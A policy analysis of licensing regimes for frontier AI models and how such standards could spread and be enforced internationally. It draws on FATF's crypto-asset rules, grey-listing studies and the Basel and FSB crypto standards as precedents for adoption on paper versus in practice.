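# International uptake and enforcement of licensing regimes for frontier AI

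## What a licence for an AI model is, and how such a rule spreads between countries

AI licensing requires a developer to get permission from a public authority before training or releasing an AI model. Most proposals confine it to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. There is no agreed cutoff for "near". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading developers, includes models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Several governments now require notice, filing or clearance for frontier models, or obtain it in practice without requiring it. Their rules differ in what they require and when, and no common standard connects them. Whether countries would adopt a common standard, and what anyone could do about a developer or state that stayed outside it, depends first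 on what the standard would contain.

### From publication to permission

The weakest obligation is to publish information, such as how a developer tests its models or which dangerous capabilities it has found. The authority can punish a developer for publishing nothing or for making a false statement. But a developer that truthfully reports an alarming result has complied, and the authority cannot stop it from releasing the model.

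Registration puts a developer or a model on an authority's list. According to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay on American proposals by Guha, Lawrence and other Stanford scholars, registration differs from publication mainly in that it informs the government rather than the public. An authority can usually stop anyone who is not on the list, but it cannot refuse an applicant whose form is complete. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act works this way. A person who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department within ten days and before starting work. Wilful violation can bring five years in prison, but the department does not decide whether the work is a good idea.

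A stronger rule, filing with tests, requires the developer to test the model before release and hand over the results. Formally, the authority can stop a release only if the file is incomplete. But if an official decides what counts as complete and can ask for another test with no deadline, that official has something close to a veto. Guha and colleagues observe that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing, and the American rules for medical devices combine the two. Every manufacturer registers and lists its devices. The least risky devices go on sale under general controls, while riskier ones can need approval first. A scheme's strength is therefore better judged by what the authority may refuse than by the scheme's name.

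Under a licence to release, nobody may offer the model to the public until the authority agrees, and the authority can later withdraw its agreement. But the authority cannot prevent the developer from creating the model or using it in-house. To do that, it must require a licence to train, which lets it stop a training run before the run begins. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, adds a still earlier point of control, the data centre. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its high-performance data centres, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model in one of them and another to offer the finished model to customers. A single licence could also cover several stages. For example, a release licence might depend on how securely the developer had trained the model. This saves paperwork, but the check comes too late if someone has already stolen the weights,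 the numerical parameters that make up the model.

A de facto licence is government clearance that developers in practice obtain before releasing a model, even though no law requires it. The American review of 2026 is the main candidate, although the Hoover Institution notes that the executive order behind it rules out reading it as mandatory licensing.

### The case for licensing, as its authors made it in 2023

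The first full statement of the case for licensing was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), a white paper with 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. It starts from three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without anyone predicting or noticing them, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and capabilities spread fast. When Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users had posted them on several websites within a week. Fines and other penalties after the fact are a poor remedy for such harm because they cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

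This is the appeal of requiring permission in advance, for which the paper describes two licences. A deployment licence would work like the approval of a medicine, with the developer having to show that a model meets a set of safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply earlier, and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper acknowledges that approval at this stage is less common, but it cites precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. The paper favours adding a development licence because a model can do damage before its release, through theft or through its developer's own use of it.

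The paper is now dated, since it treats the European Union's AI Act as a draft and draws its examples from medicines, aircraft and pathogens rather than from any working scheme for AI. It was also more cautious than its reputation suggests. It supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, raised the concern that licensing would overburden developers of 2023's models, and called for safety standards, test methods and expert staff to be in place first. Its division between the two licences has lasted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes up the stronger one, proposing that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, with access to the newest chips as an incentive to take part.

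Critics doubted that any government could run such a scheme. A licensing regime needs a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who must apply and agreed tests, which would take months if not years to establish, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. It might also entrench the richest companies, since they can best afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues also saw that danger and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. Guha and colleagues question whether licensing is aimed at the right problem. They recall the alarm of 2010 over home-made pathogens, which faded when the do-it-yourself biology movement turned out to be mostly beginners, and they argue that nobody had measured how much language models added to what a would-be attacker could already find in a library. That was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2023, but the question has to be asked again for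 each new generation of models. The objection about government capacity is more lasting, and it probably matters more abroad than in the United States. Few countries employ people who can judge a frontier model, so if a standard required each country to have a full licensing agency, many could comply only on paper.

### Licensing the model or the company

Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that either kind of licence can apply to an activity or to the firm that carries it out. Whether to license the activity or the firm has since become a separate dispute.

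Rules that apply to models have mostly used a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which the rule applies. The European Union presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of 2023 set its threshold at $10^{26}$, as did California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and that would have covered only models that also cost at least 100 million dollars to train. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the governor's request, calls this difference determination time. A capability test can therefore trigger a requirement for a licence to release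 a model but not, on its own, for a licence to train one.

Compute is, however, an imperfect proxy for capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capability below the compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, or using more computation when the model is answering rather than during training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), authorities in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers to report their own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

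The fullest argument for regulating companies instead comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute. Ball later joined the White House science office. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. They also show that training compute has become hard to define, because it is unclear whether to count the computation that produced synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. Two states could adopt the same threshold, count compute differently, and so disagree about whether it covers a particular model. A trigger based on measured danger would be worse in one respect, because it would give developers a reason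 not to test their models for danger.

Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, where a lapse in the firm's procedures can make a sound product dangerous overnight. This does not happen to a medicine that has already left the factory. Their sample trigger would cover any firm that spent more than one billion dollars on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also allow hybrids, such as a rule that covers everything a company does once it has trained a single model above $10^{26}$ FLOP. The trigger determines only which firms are covered, and their obligations could range from publishing information to the site licences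 and constant inspection required of a nuclear plant.

The strongest reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan appeared three weeks before their paper, so it does not answer them directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against thresholds based on general properties of the developer, customarily measures such as head count. These can miss small firms that build influential and risky models, and the report names the Chinese company DeepSeek. They can also cover a large established company that is merely trying AI out. A trigger based only on spending on general-purpose AI avoids the second problem but not the first. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a convincing answer to firms that split themselves up to stay under the limit, since courts and banking regulators have long looked through such arrangements and there are few frontier firms to watch. They admit that they have no very good answer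 to dangerous capabilities spreading to developers well behind the frontier.

That gap is wider between countries. A government can test a foreign model that its citizens are using, but it can seldom audit the foreign developer's books, and a billion dollars hires more engineers in some countries than in others. A national regulator might reasonably prefer to target the company, but the case for doing so is weaker in an international standard, which would probably still need some test of the model itself, if only as a first filter, the role the California report leaves to compute.

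### How a rule crosses borders

Political scientists call the spread of a rule between countries "diffusion" when one government's choice affects how likely others are to adopt it. Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett described four mechanisms of diffusion in 2006.

- **Coercion:** a powerful state or institution attaches a cost to refusal. In 1997 the International Monetary Fund made its rescue loan to South Korea conditional on, among other things, a law giving the central bank more independence.
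- **Competition:** a government moves because its rivals have moved. Developing countries became more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once others competing for the same investment had signed them.
- **Learning:** a government changes its mind on evidence from elsewhere. Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school in 1997 and had the results evaluated, and several Latin American governments started similar programmes after seeing them.
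- **Emulation:** a government copies a rule because respectable states have it, whatever its effects at home. From the 1950s UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, encouraged its members to create science-policy offices, and many did so with hardly any scientists to coordinate.

Why a government adopts a rule probably affects whether it applies the rule afterwards. A government that has learned that a rule works has a reason to apply it, while one that passed the rule to secure a loan or to look modern has less reason to, because it got most of what it wanted when the law was published.

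The Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012, is the European Union's power to set global rules without other countries' agreement. A company that wants European customers must follow European law, and if separate versions of a product would cost too much, it follows that law everywhere. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data-protection regulation to its consumers worldwide. Foreign legislatures may then enact similar laws, as Brazil did that year. The effect depends on how hard a product is to divide by market. A developer trains an AI model once for all its markets, so a licence condition on training is difficult to confine to one of them. A condition on release is easier to confine, because the developer can release the same model in one country and withhold it in another.

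Regulatory arbitrage works against the spread of licensing rules. It means moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules while still serving customers elsewhere, as shipowners do when they register vessels in Liberia or Panama and trade worldwide. An AI developer could train its models where no licence is required and sell access over the internet. The country where the developer is based, its home state, would have no licensing rule to enforce, and the host states, where its customers live, would be unable to reach the developer to enforce theirs.

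A country can also adopt a standard through paper compliance, which means passing the required law and then neither supervising nor enforcing it. Even rich countries with experienced agencies can do this. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a federal database, with penalties of up to thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation which found that almost 55% of the trials in one sample had broken the reporting rules and that officials had avoided punishing anyone.

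A country's statutes show whether it has passed a licensing rule, but finding out whether it applies the rule takes other evidence, such as inspections, refused applications and penalties. This evidence needs careful reading, because a country may have fined no one either because every developer obeys or because nobody checks.

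## Licensing crypto-asset firms: a worldwide standard, adopted on paper faster than in practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body, has collected this kind of evidence on crypto-assets such as bitcoin every year since 2020. It asks governments whether they require crypto-asset firms to obtain a licence or register, whether they have licensed any, and whether they have ever inspected or punished one. Like AI, the industry is young, hard for officials to understand, and able to serve customers in countries where it has no office. But it has a great many firms, most of them small, while frontier AI has a few large ones.

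The G7 governments founded FATF in 1989 to combat money laundering. It writes rules for countries to adopt, but it does not make law and is not based on a treaty. Its members agree by consensus on 40 recommendations, according to *The participation of low and middle-income countries in the Financial Action Task Force*, a briefing from the anti-corruption research centre U4. The members are two regional organisations and 38 mostly rich countries and territories, one of which, Russia, is suspended. Most other governments belong to one of nine regional bodies that endorse the same recommendations, and the network covers 205 countries and territories.

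### What the standard requires

In October 2018 FATF extended its Recommendation 15, on new technologies, to virtual asset service providers (VASPs), the firms that exchange, transfer or hold crypto-assets for customers. Under an interpretive note of June 2019, a country has to assess how criminals could use the industry, license or register the VASPs on its territory, look for firms that operate without permission, and supervise those that have it. At a minimum, the duty to license covers companies created in the country and individuals who run such a business from there. A country may ban the industry instead, but then it has to find and punish those who ignore the ban.

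The standard accepts either a licence or a registration, and FATF's figures do not separate the two. Some of the countries counted as having adopted it may therefore do little more than keep a list of firms. Even these countries are supposed to refuse some applicants, because the standard requires them to keep criminals and their associates from owning or managing a VASP. But *Can the Implementation of FATF Standards on Cryptoassets be Strengthened?* (2023), a RUSI study of 30 evaluation reports, found that countries often overlooked this requirement.

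The best-known part of the standard is the travel rule, which FATF adapted from its rules for bank transfers. When a customer of one VASP sends bitcoin to a customer of another, the first firm must collect information identifying the sender and the recipient and pass it on immediately and securely. Both firms must keep the information. The rule works only if both firms apply it, and a VASP in a country that has adopted it may find that its counterpart abroad has no system for receiving the data. The industry calls this the sunrise issue, because the rule takes effect in different countries at different times. Even countries that have the rule may apply it differently. In 2023, as RUSI pointed out, the European Union was planning to cover every transaction and the United Kingdom only those above 1,000 dollars.

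### How FATF puts pressure on a country

FATF cannot fine a government or take it to court. Its pressure starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries examine how well a country follows FATF's recommendations. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the timetable. FATF's secretariat sets the dates at least six months before the visit and assembles about five experts, including at least one each in law, finance and law enforcement. They study the country's laws and data and spend about ten working days there. They then spend at least 27 weeks drafting the report and arguing over it with the government. The plenary, the meeting of all FATF's members, has the final say on the text but can overrule the assessors only by a consensus that excludes the country concerned. For each recommendation,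 the report rates the country's laws as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. A separate part assesses how well the system works in practice, and it carries more weight in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025.

A country with poor results has a year to fix the problems. If it does not, FATF can put it on the grey list, its public list of countries under increased monitoring. FATF updates the list every February, June and October. Countries on the grey list have promised to reform. Those that refuse to cooperate can end up on the black list, and FATF then calls on other governments to take measures against them. The grey list carries no sanctions. As U4 notes in a separate briefing, FATF does not ask for closer checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and many countries leave the list within five years.

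The penalty comes from banks. A bank in a small country usually makes international payments through a correspondent bank, a large foreign bank that holds an account for it. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, many of these large banks build country-risk categories into automated compliance software and typically update them only when FATF publishes its list. Payments that used to go through automatically are then held for a manual check. Some banks end the relationship instead. Julia Morse, a political scientist, calls this market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She says it requires the international body to be a credible judge of policy and the countries it monitors to be competing for capital.

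Vanuatu met the second condition. FATF put it on the grey list after a bad evaluation in 2015, and Australian and American banks closed their accounts there. Parliament quickly passed the amendments FATF prescribed, and FATF took Vanuatu off the list, but the European Commission kept it on its own list. According to a commentator cited by U4, Vanuatu's banks and exporters now face tighter rules than those of Australia or Canada.

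A FATF mutual evaluation covers all 40 recommendations, so a bad mark on crypto-assets alone will not normally put a country on the grey list. The threat of listing is therefore weaker for Recommendation 15 than for the recommendations as a whole. A proposal to certify countries for AI, modelled partly on FATF, would tie its penalties to AI alone.

### What a listing costs

Economists disagree about how much harm the grey list does. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reviews earlier studies, several of which found little effect. Kudrle followed 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found hardly any systematic effect on their share of offshore banking. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro looked at 126 countries and found that listing did not reduce the money coming in through banks. But Collin, Cook and Soramaki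 counted monthly payments on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders, and found that 7 to 10% fewer payments reached a country after its listing, with no consistent change in the payments it sent. Morse compared 39 countries between 2010 and 2015, ten of them grey-listed, and found that bank inflows to the listed countries fell by 15 to 16%.

All such studies struggle to isolate the effect of a listing, because FATF lists countries with weak financial supervision, and those countries may be losing foreign capital anyway. Kida and Paetzold tried to separate the effect of listing from that of weak supervision with lasso, a statistical procedure that picks a few useful variables out of many. They started with 2,842 candidates, from exchange rates to American interest rates, and used lasso to select the variables that best predicted capital flows and those that best predicted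 a listing. The final regression controlled for both sets. In data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP when FATF listed a country, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5%. That is as large as the falls many countries suffer in a financial crisis. But listings make up only about 0.7% of the observations, and the estimate ranges from 4.8 to 8.2% of GDP depending on how many quarters around the announcement are counted as part of the event.

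Lagarda and Verastegui used related methods on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had listed, and estimated a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows immediately before and after publication of the list, to separate the effect of the listing from what banks had already expected, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. When a country leaves the list, it recovers only 40 to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. The losses are concentrated in emerging economies and in countries open to trade and foreign capital.

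Even this lower estimate has weaknesses. The effect on bank inflows is not statistically significant without controls for American interest rates and other conditions. The data also cover only formal channels, and the study warns that some of the money may have moved to informal ones, including crypto-assets. A listing could thus push business towards the industry that Recommendation 15 is meant to bring under control. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, finds significant negative correlations mainly for 2008 to 2015 and some positive ones later, for example with the value of the stock market. One possible explanation is that since February 2016 FATF has added only countries that had committed to reform. Banks also have other governments' lists and commercial services that screen individual customers, so they may learn little from a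 grey-listing.

A listing probably reduces the foreign capital an emerging economy receives. The newer, lower estimates deserve more trust than the 7.6% figure because they draw on more listings and test the timing directly. These studies offer little evidence about how such pressure would affect a great power, because their samples consist mainly of emerging and developing countries, and Kida and Paetzold excluded China as too unlike the rest. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China.

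### Whether pressure produces more than a statute

In *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, Nershi (2024) credits the listing process with near-universal adoption of FATF's standards and gives two possible reasons for it. Governments may want to protect themselves from the harm of money laundering, or they may be giving way to outside pressure. Pressure can work even if a listing does little harm, as long as governments expect harm. U4 cites 2009 work by Jason Sharman in which the fear of capital flight pushes governments to comply, just as actual flight does.

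If countries adopt the standard mainly because of pressure, much of their compliance is likely to be only on paper, and there is some evidence of this. The United Nations' Office of the Special Adviser on Africa reported in 2022 that some countries had rushed laws through under threat of sanctions, then retreated from applying them because they lacked political will, money and technical knowledge. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue in a 2025 study, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still have real costs.

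Morse takes the opposite view in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. According to the summary published by UCLA, she argues that banks in a listed country lose foreign business and therefore lobby at home for new laws, which eventually leads to "deep and significant" improvements. This mechanism is plausible for banking, where the regulated firms are also the ones that suffer from the listing, but less convincing for crypto-assets. A country's banks have good reason to want the listing lifted, but no particular reason to care whether anyone inspects the local crypto exchange after FATF's assessors leave.

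### The ratings

FATF's record on Recommendation 15 allows a more direct check, since it covers both the law and what the authorities have done with it. By April 2026, assessors had rated 149 countries, according to the seventh yearly update, published in July (FATF, 2026). One was compliant, 51 were largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. The share rated compliant or largely compliant stayed at about a quarter from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 30% in 2025 and 35% in 2026. The non-compliant share was 15% in 2022, when only 54 countries had a rating, then 25% in 2024 and 22% in 2026.

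Seven years after the interpretive note, about one rated country in three has laws that broadly meet the standard. The ratings cover rules and powers on the books, and they are often old; that of the United States dates from 2020. The only fully compliant country is the Bahamas, which received its rating in 2022. In November of that year FTX, a large crypto exchange based there, collapsed, and an American jury later convicted its founder of fraud. Recommendation 15 deals with money laundering rather than the safety of customers' money, so the rating was not necessarily wrong, but it did not show that the industry was well run.

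FATF's own members do much better than other countries. Of the 33 members with a rating, 23 are largely compliant, compared with about a quarter of the other countries rated. But Belgium, an original member, was rated non-compliant in 2025. Among non-members, FATF finds that countries with less administrative capacity have the most trouble. Unlike most FATF members, major members of the Basel Committee declined to apply its standard on banks' crypto-assets.

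### From passing a law to using it

The ratings do not show whether a country has ever used its law. FATF relies on a survey for that, which 147 of the 205 countries answered in 2026, and it assumes that the other 58 have made no progress. Not every respondent answered every question, so the percentages that FATF publishes are based on different numbers of countries. The table shows each percentage next to the equivalent share of all 205 countries.

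| What countries report, 2026 | Number | Share of answers, as FATF counts | Share of all 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require VASPs to have a licence or register | 95 | 73% of 130 | 46% |
| Have licensed or registered at least one | 76 | 58% of 130 | 37% |
| Have inspected a VASP | 77 | 81% of 95 | 38% |
| Have taken action against a VASP | 67 | 71% of 95 | 33% |
| Have passed the travel rule | 91 | 83% of 109 | 44% |
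| Have acted on compliance with the travel rule | 36 | 40% of 91 | 18% |

The last column makes enforcement look slightly weaker than it is, because it also counts the 21 countries that ban VASPs outright and so have no firms to license. But even when 16 of those countries are added to the 67 in the table, only 83 countries, or about 40% of the total, report having acted against a firm. Nineteen countries have a licensing law but have not yet issued a licence or registration.

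The share of countries that have issued one appears to have fallen, from 65% in 2025 to 58% in 2026, but the number was 76 in both years. Only the base changed, growing from 117 answers to 130. Nearly all the growth was in countries with neither a law nor a bill in progress, which went from four to 18. The 117 answers in 2025 match the number of countries that said they permitted the industry in whole or in part. Only 107 said so in 2026, so the 130 must include other countries, presumably ones that had not yet decided what to do about crypto-assets. If the base were still the countries that permit the industry, the share would have risen to 71%. The unchanged count is the safer measure, and it indicates that licensing progressed little in a year.

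The travel rule figures are distorted in the opposite direction. FATF's press release leads with the finding that 83% of the countries surveyed have passed the rule, up from 73% a year earlier. That is 91 of 109 answers, but FATF did not ask countries that were still undecided about the industry, and 91 is only 44% of all 205 countries. Six more countries had the rule than a year earlier, while the number of answers fell by eight, and that fall accounts for about half of the percentage increase. Adoption was again much higher among FATF members, with 34 of 38 having the rule, compared with 57 of the other 167 countries.

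Enforcement of the travel rule is weaker still, and FATF gives inconsistent figures for it. In the summary of its update, FATF reports that almost half of the countries with the rule have never acted on it. In the body, it reports 55 of 91, or 60%, which is more reliable because it includes the count. FATF's explanation is that many of these laws are new and supervisors are still preparing.

Governments filled in the survey themselves and nobody checked the answers. Some countries reported that they had inspected VASPs and also that they had never licensed one, which FATF calls confusing. Of the countries that answered, 73% say they require a licence or registration, but outside assessors found that only 59 of 149 countries (40%) had met or mostly met that part of the standard. Some of the difference is due to old ratings, and some is probably due to governments judging themselves leniently.

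In one respect, though, counting countries makes the standard look weaker than it is, because a country with hardly any crypto business counts as much as the United States. FATF also publishes a table of its members and 31 other places with large markets or many users, 69 in all, which together account for about 97% of the world market. Of these, 58 report a law requiring a licence or registration, and another six have a ban. Action has been taken against a firm in 53 of the 69. Most of the countries with no rules have little crypto business. Frontier AI is more concentrated than the crypto industry, so a common standard could reach most of it with very few adopters, provided they included the countries where the main developers are based and those developers didn't move.

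### Firms abroad, bans, and software without an owner

A small share of the market can do a lot of damage. According to FATF, a financial group in Cambodia laundered at least four billion dollars between August 2021 and January 2025, including proceeds from online fraud and North Korean thefts. When the issuer of a dollar-linked token froze 29 million dollars of the group's money, the group launched its own token and advertised it as impossible to freeze. Cambodia was on the grey list in February 2021. It now reports that it requires VASPs to be licensed or registered and has acted against some of them. It has no travel rule, and its latest rating, from 2021, is non-compliant.

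Offshore VASPs, which serve customers in countries where they have no legal or physical presence, are the clearest case of regulatory arbitrage. Some advise customers to disguise their location with a virtual private network, and some offer lower prices because they spend less on compliance. An offshore firm may also pose as an ordinary retail customer to open an account at a licensed exchange, then run its own customers' trades through the account. The standard's minimum rule makes such arbitrage possible because it assigns each firm to the country where the firm is created or located. RUSI's analysts found that even this rule was unclear in practice in one country, whose law left it uncertain whether a firm created there but physically present elsewhere needed a licence.

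Many host states have therefore gone further than the standard requires. Of 114 countries that answered, 43 demand a licence from at least some firms that are neither created nor located on their territory. They look for a connection such as advertising aimed at residents, accounts opened by residents, or use of the local payment system. Some also insist that the firm employ a compliance officer in the country, with full access to customer data. If a firm ignores them, authorities can issue a public warning, have its app removed from app stores, cut it off from local banks, and finally prosecute. Most of these measures work through another company that the host state can reach. They also depend on the authorities knowing that the firm exists. Some firms do not apply for a licence, and RUSI describes regulators trawling the internet and social media to find them.

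A ban might look like a way to avoid all this work. The share of respondents with a full or partial ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. The latest increase, from 20% to 23%, again reflects a smaller number of respondents, since 33 countries had bans in both 2025 and 2026. But full bans rose from 17 to 21 as partial bans declined. Bans are most common in the Middle East and North Africa.

An authority that bans VASPs still has to find them, which takes much the same skills as supervising them. FATF is again inconsistent about enforcement. It says in its summary that countries with bans have made no progress in punishing illegal operators, but reports in the body that 16 of the 21 countries with full bans have taken some action, up from 9 of 17 a year earlier. On those figures enforcement has improved, although a single warning letter might count as action. Assessors have rated 22 countries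 with full or partial bans, and found only six largely compliant and none fully compliant.

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is harder to regulate than either. It uses programs on a blockchain to let people trade or lend crypto-assets without a firm in the middle. FATF applies its standard to DeFi arrangements that somebody controls, whether visibly or from behind the scenes, and accepts that it cannot apply it to those that nobody controls. Few governments have drawn these distinctions in practice. Of 142 that answered, 132 have not identified any DeFi arrangement on their territory that the standard covers. Four require such arrangements to have a licence or register, two have licensed or registered one, and one has taken enforcement action. An open-weight AI model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is easier to regulate before release, because it has an identifiable developer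 and a licence requirement could stop its release. After release, it presents much the same difficulty as DeFi.

People can also send crypto-assets directly from one private wallet to another. The travel rule binds firms, so it does not cover these transfers. Of the 66 countries that rated the risk from them, 58 called it high, but only 31 of 133 collect figures on how much money moves this way.

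## Bank rules for crypto-assets: a standard that major members declined to apply

FATF's standard is meant to keep criminals out of firms that deal in crypto-assets. Banks that hold crypto-assets themselves fall under a different standard, meant to prevent a crash in the price of bitcoin from ruining a bank. It was set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres. The Committee agrees on minimum rules, chiefly on how much capital banks must have, which each member is then supposed to write into its own law. The Basel Committee (2025) says that its decisions have no legal force and that it relies on its members' commitments.

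### The standard and its arithmetic

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. To work out how much it needs, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, adds up the results, and holds capital of at least 8% of the total. A loan of 100 to an ordinary company, with a weight of 100%, needs 8 of capital. In December 2022 the Committee set the weight for bitcoin and most similar assets at 1,250%, so that an exposure of 100 needs

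$$100 \times 12.5 \times 0.08 = 100.$$

The bank therefore has to cover the whole holding with its shareholders' money, so depositors would lose nothing if bitcoin became worthless. Most banks must also keep a buffer of 2.5% on top of the 8%, which raises the requirement to 131, more than the bank could lose on the asset. The rule allows banks to own bitcoin, but few would want to, because the same 100 of capital would support 1,250 of company loans.

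Only some crypto-assets get this weight. The Committee's 2021 proposal, as Markets Media reported at the time, divided crypto-assets into two groups. Group 1 included certain tokenised assets, such as a bond recorded on a blockchain, and certain stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Banks could treat these assets much like traditional ones if the assets met certain conditions. Group 2 was everything else, including bitcoin. The final standard splits each group in two and lets banks offset some opposite positions against each other in one of the Group 2 classes. It also limits a bank's total Group 2 holdings, normally to below 1% of its core capital and never to more than 2%.

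Even a bank that wants to comply may struggle to sort its holdings. Bloomberg, which sells software for the purpose, says it found about 1,700 investment funds that might count as crypto exposure under the standard, according to The Paypers' *Bloomberg adds Basel crypto exposure classification*. About half did not mention crypto-assets in their stated strategy. Banks also make the first judgement about whether their crypto-assets meet the conditions for Group 1. The data published with the Basel Committee's *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly* (2026) reflect the banks' own judgements, and supervisors may disagree with them.

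### A postponed start and an unfinished review

The standard was due to take effect on 1 January 2025, but the Committee's oversight body postponed it by a year. In July 2024 the Committee made it stricter by narrowing the criteria for favourable treatment of stablecoins and requiring banks to disclose their crypto exposures, both from 1 January 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Basel Committee releases final disclosure framework for banks’ crypto exposures*.

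By late 2025 the press was reporting that the United States and the United Kingdom would not implement the standard as written. That November, six weeks before the start date, the Basel Committee agreed to speed up a review of parts of it. In its announcement, the Committee cited recent developments in the crypto market and did not mention any refusal. It is plausible that the refusals caused the review, since a standard for international banks is of little use without the banks of New York and London, but the evidence for this is press reports and timing.

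The review has moved slowly. The oversight body endorsed it in March 2026, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), and in May the Basel Committee (2026) promised an update later in the year. Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reported that after its September meeting the Committee still expected to give that update by the end of 2026. The Committee met again in November, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the review as continuing. A year after announcing the review, the Committee had neither revised nor withdrawn the standard, so a country that had applied it on time was enforcing a rule the Committee was still reconsidering.

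### The wider framework and its peer review

The Basel standard covers only banks. In July 2023 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities and standard-setters such as the Basel Committee, published a broader framework at the request of the G20 governments. One set of recommendations deals with firms that trade, hold or lend crypto-assets, and another with stablecoins used in several countries. Both sets are non-binding and focus on risks to the financial system as a whole.

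The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on FSB Global Regulatory Framework for Crypto-asset Activities* (2025) assessed how far governments had implemented the framework by August 2025. The review team came mostly from national authorities and relied mainly on a questionnaire that governments filled in. The review covered most of the Board's members, counting the European Union as one, and ten other jurisdictions that volunteered.

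| Stage reached by August 2025 | Rules for crypto-asset firms | Rules for stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 6 | 11 |
| Partial rules | 3 | 3 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Framework proposed but not final | 4 | 4 |
| Final framework | 11 (39%) | 5 (17%) |
| Total | 28 | 29 |

The United States is the extra entry in the stablecoin column. It did not answer the questionnaire because Congress was passing legislation and a presidential working group was publishing its own report at the time. The reviewers used public documents instead and left the country out of the count for crypto-asset firms, so the 39% excludes one of the most important markets. They also acknowledge that some other places with substantial crypto business did not take part.

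Five of the ten volunteers had final rules for crypto-asset firms (the Bahamas, Bermuda, Chile, Nigeria and Thailand), compared with six of the 18 Board members counted. FATF's figures show the opposite pattern. The most likely explanation for the volunteers' higher share is that governments with finished laws are more willing to volunteer for inspection. If so, the share among countries outside the sample is probably lower. However, the review lowers the sample's share by listing China and Saudi Arabia as having no framework, although both prohibit crypto-asset activities, an approach that FATF's standard allows. Excluding these two countries raises the share with final rules for firms to 42%.

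A final framework may still leave out much of what the Board recommended. The European Union's law on crypto-asset markets counts as final, but it does not cover lending and borrowing in crypto-assets, which the review calls inconsistent with the recommendations. Such loans let customers take larger positions than their own money allows, so a fall in prices can force them to sell and push prices down further. Only Bermuda and the Bahamas regulate these services comprehensively. Hong Kong, South Korea, Thailand and Türkiye prohibit firms from offering them.

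According to the review, most governments addressed money laundering first, then customer protection and market fairness, and financial stability last. That order fits the idea that governments act first where outside pressure is greatest. It may also reflect difficulty, since a duty to identify customers is easier to write than a capital rule for a new kind of firm. Supervision lagged behind legislation, and even the jurisdictions most concerned with financial stability had conducted few examinations designed for crypto-asset firms.

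The reviewers warn that regulatory arbitrage could concentrate the riskiest activities in places with weaker rules and let losses spread back across borders, but they do not estimate how many firms have moved. Licensing authorities also told them about more immediate problems. They said it is often unclear in which country a crypto business needs its licence, and some authorities lack the staff and technology to find unlicensed firms.

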